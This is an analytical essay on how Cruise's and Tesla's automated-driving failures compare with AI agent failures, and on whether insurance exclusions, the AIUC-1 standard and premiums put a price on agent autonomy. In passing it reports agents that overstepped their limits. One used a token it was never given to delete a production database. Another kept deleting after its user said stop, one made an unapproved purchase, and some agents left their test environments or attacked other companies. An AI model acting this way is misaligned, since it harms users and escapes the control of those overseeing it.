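For more than a year after the pause, GM executives said Cruise's robotaxis would soon return, according to Mathews (2024) in Fortune. On December 10, 2024, GM announced it would stop funding the robotaxis. GM (2024) cited the time and resources needed to expand the business and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. The announcement did not mention the crash. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, according to *GM will no longer fund Cruise’s robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024).

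GM probably quit mainly because of cost. Its strongest reason to quit over the crash alone came in the winter of 2023–24, when Cruise had no driverless permits in California and several agencies were investigating, but GM waited until more than 13 months after the suspension.

But the crash made the cost harder to justify. Cruise had stopped carrying passengers, while the DMV's order left its competitor Waymo free to operate, so some of the competition GM complained about resulted from Cruise's absence. Although the crash and the disclosures explain why the cars stopped in 2023, money better explains why GM gave up on bringing them back.

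GM kept working on automation but moved Cruise's technical work toward systems for personal cars, including Super Cruise. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. This shift reduced autonomy, though only part of the reduction counts as deterrence, because GM might have made the same choice without the crash.

### Tesla drivers who did not brake

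The first widely reported Autopilot death came in May 2016, when Joshua Brown's Tesla drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway. Six years later, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was investigating 830,000 Teslas. It had found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, Fortune (2022) reported.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports on a much larger review, covering 956 crashes from early 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these 211 crashes, investigators could estimate how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

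| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

NHTSA was also able to determine how drivers responded in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged even though they were not paying enough attention to the road, much as a developer can approve a permission prompt without reading it. NHTSA also criticized Autopilot for resisting manual steering and switching off when drivers kept steering, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving, and for having a name that suggested they were not in control.

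The 82% describes drivers who crashed, not Tesla drivers in general. Suppose 1,000 drivers come upon a stopped truck and 990 brake in time. A study of crashes would include only the other ten, and nearly all of them would look inattentive. NHTSA's figures are good evidence that the checks miss some inattentive drivers, but they can't show how many.

### A safeguard that owners could partly switch off

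In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every model it had built with Autopilot. It issued a software update that added more warnings and changed the controls. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings on driver monitoring but agreed to the update, according to Electrek (2024). By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received it, based on the counts in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

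That percentage is a share of cars, so it is weak evidence of whether their drivers watch the road. Just over four months after the recall, NHTSA began investigating whether it had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), the agency found no difference in when the warnings began in tests with the camera obscured.

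Tesla adapted, but the change was weak and came after years of federal investigation. Owners could leave part of the update off.

In March 2026, NHTSA escalated an investigation into FSD crashes in sun glare, dust and other poor visibility, covering about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine incidents, including a fatal crash in November 2023. Tesla began work on better detection of impaired cameras on June 28, 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash. The improvement might have affected three of the nine incidents, according to Tesla's analysis.

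A second investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal crashes, citing federal records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026).

### More customers, but how attentive?

Tesla's sales show no sign that this record put buyers off. In the third quarter of 2026, more than 75% of its new cars in North America came with paid FSD, up from 55% the quarter before, according to Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026). Worldwide, the number of paying FSD customers had risen 67% in a year, to about 1.75 million.

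These figures don't show how many customers gave up FSD. Tesla had about 1.05 million paying customers a year earlier. If 200,000 of them had quit after reading about a crash, some 900,000 new customers would still have produced the same total. Gazzetta's Greek news report *Το 75% των νέων αγοραστών Tesla στη Βόρεια Αμερική επιλέγει το FSD* notes that Tesla does not publish how long people keep their subscriptions. Tesla had also stopped selling FSD for a single payment in most markets, so a curious buyer could try it for $99 a month. Customers who pay for FSD may also use it rarely or watch it closely.

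NHTSA's crash data are weak evidence of whether Tesla drivers became more attentive. Frontal collisions made up 32% of the crashes in its detailed review, which ran to August 2022, and 13% of those from the following year. That drop could suggest greater attention, but the number of frontal collisions rose from about 2.6 a month to 5.7. Both trends are hard to interpret because the number of Teslas grew and the second group of crashes came through a federal order that requires manufacturers to report them. NHTSA drew similar conclusions about drivers from both groups.

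A better measure would be how often drivers look away per hour of Autopilot use, including hours without a crash. Tesla could compare this rate for the same owners before and after the recall update, and in the weeks around a well-publicized death. The update and the news would need separate comparisons, because the update's more frequent warnings could make drivers more attentive even if they never heard about the death.

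### Driver or maker

Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly told drivers to stay ready to take over. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that many drivers in accidents said their cars gave no warning before behaving erratically. In August 2025, a Miami jury assigned a third of the blame for a 2019 Autopilot death to Tesla and the rest to the driver.

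NHTSA's approach is more useful for preventing the next crash. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" had apparently played a role, meaning that the driver did something wrong that Tesla could have predicted and designed against. A Tesla driver is an obvious candidate for Elish's moral crumple zone because he is the nearest human when the software fails, but blaming him did not excuse Tesla. The same reasoning applies to Meta and Muse's "Allow Always" option.

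Cruise's early account of its crash was accurate about who hit the pedestrian first. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting news reports that blamed the robotaxi for that impact, and so left out what the robotaxi did next. Amazon's "user error" explanation for its December outage could also be accurate but incomplete.

### Should a Cruise crash lower trust in Waymo?

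A crash can also reduce trust in other companies' automated cars. But California's regulator suspended only Cruise, KQED reported, although Cruise and Waymo had both received permission to expand in San Francisco in August 2023. After the suspension, San Francisco's city attorney repeated his call for the state to reverse its expansion of automated vehicles in general (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). He had objected before the crash, however, so his statement is poor evidence that the crash changed anyone's mind.

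Such spillover can be rational, depending on what the companies share. Waymo has its own software, so Cruise's mistake about a side impact is little evidence that a Waymo car would make the same one. The Cruise case is better evidence about whether regulators can rely on what companies tell them. Tesla owners have a stronger reason to learn from one another's crashes, because many of their cars run closely related software. Many users of coding agents are in the same position. PocketOS used Cursor with an Anthropic model, so people using that model through another product had reason to take notice.

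An experiment could separate the effects that the Cruise case mixes together. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of four short news stories:

1. A story unrelated to cars.
2. A human taxi driver drags a pedestrian.
3. A robotaxi does the same, and its operator immediately tells the regulator.
4. A robotaxi does the same, and its operator leaves out the dragging.

Everyone would then choose between a free ride in another company's robotaxi and one with a human driver. The difference between the second and third groups would show how much a robotaxi crash reduces trust in other companies' robotaxis, beyond the effect of any taxi crash. The difference between the third and fourth would show the effect of concealment. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share choosing the robotaxi would take just under 400 people per group.

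### One permit and two million owners

| | Cruise robotaxis | Tesla's Autopilot and FSD | Coding and shopping agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much to delegate | One company | Each driver, within Tesla's settings | Each user or employer, within the vendor's settings |
| How an outsider can stop it | The DMV can suspend a permit at once, within California | NHTSA can investigate and press for a recall | Usually only by persuading the vendor or the user |
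| Who must report failures | The operator | The manufacturer | Usually nobody |
| Typical serious harm | Injury or death | Injury or death | Lost data, money or privacy |

Coding and shopping agents resemble Tesla much more than Cruise. Each user decides how closely to supervise and can satisfy a check without paying attention, and the vendor can change the product through an update. The laboratories' own tests are closer to Cruise, because one organization runs all the agents. Even with Cruise, no single regulator had full control, since the DMV shared oversight with the state's utilities commission and had no power in Texas or Arizona.

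Tesla is also moving toward Cruise's arrangement. On September 3, 2026, it put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA began examining their safety certification the same day (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026) reports that Tesla has promised unsupervised FSD in customers' own cars in 2027. Those owners could then stop watching with the manufacturer's approval, as Claude Code's users have been able to do since auto mode became the default.

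The comparison with cars is weakest on bodily harm. Some drivers looked away even though they were risking their lives, so people who risk only a database may be even less attentive. But developers can keep backups and undo many mistakes, so it is more reasonable for them to carry on after an error than for a driver to carry on after a near collision. Drivers must also pass a test to get a license, while developers can turn off approval prompts without being tested on whether they can recognize a dangerous command.

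Crash reporting is another difference, though the records for cars are less complete than they appear. Tesla mostly receives automatic crash data when an airbag or a similar device deploys, and only 18% of police-reported crashes in the US involve an airbag deployment. Comparing Tesla's count with all police-reported crashes could therefore make Autopilot look more than five times safer than it is. Senator Markey's office (2026) cites a Reuters investigation that found Tesla's safety claims for FSD weak and misleading. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's internal data may have led to under-reporting of FSD crashes.

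A reporting rule for agents would have to avoid the same gap. If vendors reported only the losses their own systems detected, they would miss a deletion like the one at PocketOS, where the database belonged to one company, the agent to another and the model to a third. Vendors would also have to report how many sessions had access to live systems to give a rate of losses.

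## Insurance for agent errors: whether premiums put a price on autonomy

To set a price, an insurer needs to know how many losses occur for a given amount of use, and most records of agent failures don't include that figure. With it, an insurer could charge more to companies whose agents can delete live data without approval. Those companies would then have a reason to be careful even if they hadn't heard about any publicized failures. By late 2026, insurers were excluding AI from some policies and selling special cover for it in others, but none had published prices that depend on how much an agent may do alone.

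### How a loss becomes a premium

An underwriter, who decides whether to accept a risk and at what price, estimates how often losses will happen and how much each one will cost. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss. The premium is higher because the insurer also has to pay its staff, hold money for bad years and make a profit.

In a hypothetical example, two firms would each lose $400,000 if a coding agent destroyed their production data. One has people approve the agent's changes to production, and the other doesn't. An insurer charges each firm 1.5 times its expected loss.

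| | With approvals | Without approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the loss in a year | 1% | 4% |
| Expected loss | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| Premium if the insurer can tell the firms apart | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| Premium if it can't, and insures equal numbers of each | $15,000 | $15,000 |

With separate prices, going without approvals adds $18,000 a year to the careless firm's premium, so the firm would save money by adding them if the reviews cost less than that. If the insurer charges both firms the same price, neither firm's premium depends on what it does.

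The single price may not last either. The careful firm is paying $15,000 to insure an expected loss of $4,000, so it may drop its cover. If all the careful firms leave, the insurer has to charge the rest $24,000. This is adverse selection, in which the customers most likely to have a loss are also the most eager to buy insurance. Moral hazard is when customers take less care once they are insured. Unlike risk compensation, it depends on someone else paying for the loss. For example, a firm might stop requiring approval for an agent's changes because its insurer would pay for a deletion.

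Insurers can leave part of the loss with the customer through a deductible, the amount the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. With a $100,000 deductible, dropping approvals raises the firm's expected cost by 3% of $100,000, or $3,000 a year. If approvals take up $5,000 of staff time a year, the firm would still drop them unless the deductible exceeded about $167,000.

An exclusion removes a type of loss from the policy, so the firm bears the whole $12,000 difference in expected losses. This restores its reason to be careful, provided it knows about the exclusion. An insurer can also require approvals as a condition of cover, but it then has to check that staff review the actions they approve. A firm could truthfully report that its permission prompts are on while its staff click through them, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did when they saw a dangerous command.

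### Exclusions that ignore how much the agent may do

General liability insurance pays when other people claim that a business injured them, damaged their property or, for example, defamed them. Many US insurers use standard wording from ISO, part of the data company Verisk, which made three exclusions for generative AI available in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's descriptions:

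- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the cover for a company's products and completed work.

The definition of generative AI in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers any trained system with "the ability to create content or responses", including code. This includes a coding agent whether it asks before every command or runs without asking in bypass mode, so a company can't avoid these exclusions by restricting its agent.

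The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes its opening, which excludes claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. An absolute exclusion reproduced in DAC Beachcroft's *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026) adds "by any person or entity". Read literally, those words could leave a company without cover because its supplier used an agent that the company may have no way to supervise.

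It is unclear how many businesses have lost cover. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counts 2,369 exclusion records in force and no replacement product from a state-licensed insurer. But in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, warns that an insurer may file an exclusion without applying it. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. According to *The coverage gap* (aicentral), AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI but said it had "no plans to implement" the exclusion immediately.

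The general liability exclusions also have little to do with the failures that users of agents have reported. The standard US policy does not count electronic data as tangible property, and it covers other people's claims, not the policyholder's own losses. Crane probably couldn't have claimed for PocketOS's deleted database under such a policy even before Verisk wrote the new forms. The exclusions would matter more in a case like Robb's keyboard sale if a visitor had been hurt because an agent sent him to the wrong place.

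An exclusion could still make companies nervous about AI in general. But Kenneally thinks many have lost cover without knowing it, and brokers were still urging clients to check in October, according to Recamara (2026) in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*. A company that learns of an exclusion only when its insurer rejects a claim will have had no reason to change its agent's settings beforehand.

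### When the agent already had permission

Cyber insurance is a more likely source of payment after an agent deletes data. It covers losses such as the cost of restoring systems and the income lost while they are down, but usually only after a security event such as a break-in. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (August 2026) describes how agents can cause losses without a security event, because they may be using access the company deliberately gave them.

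If Kiro never exceeded its permissions in Amazon's December outage, as Amazon's description suggests, nobody broke in, and a company with a similar loss might struggle to show that a security event had occurred. PocketOS's agent used a token that nobody had meant it to have, which looks a little more like unauthorized access. An insurer could therefore treat the same deletion differently depending on whether the agent had been given the credential or had found it. Some policies also cover "system failure" without an attack, but coverage would depend largely on how they define the term.

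This could give companies a reason to restrict access, since giving an agent broad permissions might weaken their claim. But this incentive is an accident of wording, and companies would have to understand the wording to respond to it. Insurers also seem to be reducing the uncertainty. Reuters found that they were mostly clarifying how existing cover applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE, for example, said that its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Some executives, however, were discussing an exclusion for costly decisions by an agent that was working as designed.

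Cyber insurance is more likely to cover the victim of someone else's agent than the agent's operator. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), from Stewarts, a law firm that handles insurance disputes, explains that a typical cyber policy applies to unauthorized access whether the intruder is a person or software. On that reading, a loss like Hugging Face's would probably be covered, but a liability like OpenAI's might not be, because an operator's cyber policy doesn't automatically pay for attacks its agent launches on others.

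### Who sells cover for agents' mistakes

A few companies sell policies written for AI. Armilla launched one in April 2025 with underwriters at Lloyd's, the London market where groups of insurers share risks (Armilla, 2025). It later offered coverage limits of up to $25 million. Armilla tests a model for weaknesses before agreeing to cover it and checks the customer's risk management against international standards. It refuses to cover some uses, including medical diagnosis and mental health apps, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026).

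Munich Re, one of the world's largest insurers, covers both companies that build AI models and companies that use them. Michael von Gablenz, its head of AI insurance, thinks AI insurance could outgrow cyber insurance. That would take some time, since Deloitte forecasts an AI insurance market of at most $4.8 billion a year by 2032, while cyber insurance was already worth nearly $15 billion in 2025. The broker Founder Shield includes AI malfunctions in professional policies, which for an extra premium can also cover an AI that orders too much stock, an error similar to Operator's purchase of eggs for Fowler.

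The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with a standard for agents called AIUC-1. Its founders include a former Anthropic employee and METR's former chief operating officer. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, says it was the first company to take out a policy backed by the standard, and that its agents can now be insured "just like any other employee". But Phil Dawson of Armilla says a commercial real estate firm that tried to insure its agent as a regular employee had to buy a special policy instead.

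Several of these products depend on an inspection, the usual remedy for adverse selection. In the example with two firms, an inspector who could reliably tell which one used approvals would restore the $18,000 difference. Whether premiums reflect autonomy therefore depends on what the inspector checks.

### What AIUC-1 asks of an agent

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, includes the standard's requirements. Each requirement lists controls that a company "should" have and others that it "may" have. Outside auditors check the controls, and AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. The table compares some earlier failures with the closest control.

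| Failure | Closest control in AIUC-1 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's agent used a token from an unrelated file | Secure storage of credentials, for example limiting access by tool and session | Should |
| Operator bought eggs without asking | Limits on the rate and value of transactions | Should |
| Operator bought eggs without asking | Human approval for sensitive operations | May |
| Yue's agent kept deleting after she told it to stop | A way for users to pause or stop the agent | Should, within an optional requirement |
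| OpenAI's agents left their test environment | Sandboxes that restrict files, networks and credentials | May |

The standard puts more weight on what an agent can reach than on whether a person approves its actions. A company could apparently earn the certificate without any human approval, which AIUC describes as a supplemental control. This emphasis makes sense because a $20 spending cap would have stopped Fowler's $31.43 purchase whether or not he was paying attention, while a prompt works only if somebody reads it. But caps suit purchases better than deletions. A limit on the number of requests would not have helped PocketOS, where a single request deleted the volume.

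AIUC-1 also requires outside experts to test an agent's use of tools at least every three months, including whether it takes unauthorized actions. These tests are more informative than asking whether prompts are on, because they show what the agent does. AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest in certification and warns that relying on a few testing methods could give many companies the same false confidence.

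### The search for a premium based on permissions

No published policy or price list shows an insurer charging less when a person must approve an agent's actions, or more when the agent has access to production systems. The nearest evidence comes from Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, who discuss a report by the Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for Lloyd's underwriters. Underwriters have begun to ask how people supervise AI, and the association expects a company's governance to influence its premium. However, an insurer could use the answers just to decide whether to offer a policy, and not to set its price.

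The startup AIUC told Fortune (2025) that its prices reflect how safe a system is, and another startup, Klaimee, advertises a method for turning an agent's risk score into an insurance price. Neither claim establishes that an agent's permissions change the price, or by how much. A score could depend mostly on the customer's industry and the model's error rate.

Insurers may be privately charging more for agents with broader permissions, since business policies are often negotiated individually. A broker could check by asking several insurers to quote for two hypothetical firms that are identical except that one firm's agent can change the production database without approval. If the quotes were the same, the insurers would not be charging for the extra autonomy.

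Settings can also change after the insurer has set its price. If a company bought a year's cover in January 2026, Claude Code's switch to auto mode by default that August could have given its agents more autonomy without anyone at the company deciding on it. AIUC recommends reassessing after a change to a model, its permissions or its approval thresholds. Insurers that followed this advice would have to reassess some customers every few weeks.

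### What happened when cyber insurers required a second login step

Cyber insurance is the most hopeful precedent. After ransomware claims rose steeply around 2020, insurers raised prices, and many began to require multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone. US insurers' spending on cyber claims then fell from about two thirds of premiums in 2021 to less than half in 2022.

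Higher prices could explain the whole fall, so it doesn't show that the requirement worked. Premium income grew by roughly half in 2022. With claims unchanged, 50% growth would have lowered the ratio from 67% to 45%. Ransomware gangs also collected less that year, perhaps partly because of the war in Ukraine, which disrupted some of them.

Studies of multifactor authentication give very different estimates of its benefit. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that it cut the risk of an attacker taking over an account by more than 99%. The same year, the broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' security questionnaires with their claims and found that companies using it broadly were only about 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, a reduction of roughly 30%. Both figures could be right, since attackers who can't log in may exploit a software flaw instead. But some companies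 probably overstated their protection on the questionnaire, Microsoft sells multifactor authentication, and Marsh's careful clients may have differed from the others in other ways.

The requirement to use multi-factor authentication probably reduced losses, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from those of prices and the number of attacks. It at least gave companies a clear task, and compliance was usually fairly easy to check. But in 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a customer's policy, alleging that the customer had falsely claimed to use multi-factor authentication throughout its systems.

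Insurers will need different requirements for agents, because an agent with a valid token has already passed the login. Hinton reports that Kenneally reviewed 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and judged that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them (92%). Kenneally classified the incidents herself, and her company benefits if underwriters want new kinds of evidence. Her sample also includes harms such as false statements and discrimination. Separate backups would still help with deletions.

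The best equivalents of the rule for agents are probably restrictions that a system enforces even when no one is paying attention. An insurer can check that an agent's account has no permission to delete production data, or that the backups are stored with another provider. Checking that a tired engineer reads each request would be much harder.

### Few claims, new models and shared failures

Even a large difference in risk is hard to see in a small number of claims. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms that use approvals and 100 that don't, with the same 1% and 4% risks as before. It should expect one loss a year in the first group and four in the second. But in any given year, the second group has about a 12% chance of having no more losses than the first. An insurer that set its prices from such a year's claims would conclude that approvals don't reduce losses.

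More years of data would normally solve this, but early claims may involve agents that are no longer in use. If a better model halved the risk of running agents without approvals, the right premium for the careless firm would fall from $24,000 to $12,000, and an insurer using old claims would overcharge it. If a new model had an unfamiliar weakness, the insurer could charge too little. Armilla and AIUC test agents directly, which avoids waiting for claims, but someone still has to establish that good test results are associated with fewer losses.

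A failure that hits many customers at once is a worse problem for an insurer. If an insurer covers 1,000 careful firms from the example, it expects 10 losses a year, costing $4 million, and collects $6 million in premiums. If the losses are independent, even 20 in one year would be unusual. Suppose instead that all the firms use the same model, and that each year there is a 1% chance of a faulty update that destroys every firm's data. The expected loss is still $4 million a year, but if the faulty update happens, the insurer owes $400 million at once, about 67 years of premiums.

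Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure that hits thousands of companies at once. Insurers may respond by setting low coverage limits or excluding events that affect many customers together. Neither measure directly rewards a firm for supervising its agent better, though they might do so indirectly if insurers gave better terms to firms that could catch a faulty update before it reached production.

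Most of the people in the earlier cases would get no price signal from premiums, because Armilla, Munich Re and AIUC sell mainly to companies. Someone whose agent empties her inbox pays no premium that could rise, and any protection from her card issuer covers only some purchases. She might still benefit if her vendor's insurer required safeguards like Railway's 48-hour delay before permanent deletions.

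### Whether a headline has changed a premium

No publicized agent failure has demonstrably changed a premium. The clearest response by insurers so far is a review of cyber policies, which Reuters described in August 2026, soon after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had attacked other companies. MSIG, QBE and Beazley were among the insurers adapting their wording, but Reuters mentioned no change in price and didn't identify a clause that any insurer changed because of those incidents. In December, Stewarts wrote that insurers had still not widely adopted AI exclusions that would deny cover to a victim in Hugging Face's position.

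Most of the famous cases happened too late to have caused the large wave of exclusions. PropertyCasualty360 was analyzing Verisk's forms in October 2025, before Kiro's outage, Yue's lost emails and the PocketOS deletion. Berkley's wording was public by July 2025, the month Lemkin lost his database. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that lawsuits, mostly over matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, gave insurers more reason to use exclusions. An agent that deletes its own user's files rarely leads to a lawsuit against anyone else.

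Insurers had some reason not to react to the break-ins either. The companies reported no damage that would have led to a large claim, and an insurer that already expected such failures learned little about how often they happen. A price change would be more convincing evidence if it appeared in a rate filing, because licensed US insurers generally have to justify their rates to state regulators. If a filing raised premiums for companies that give agents unsupervised access to production, and cited losses caused by agents as the reason, it would show that failures had begun to cost those companies money.
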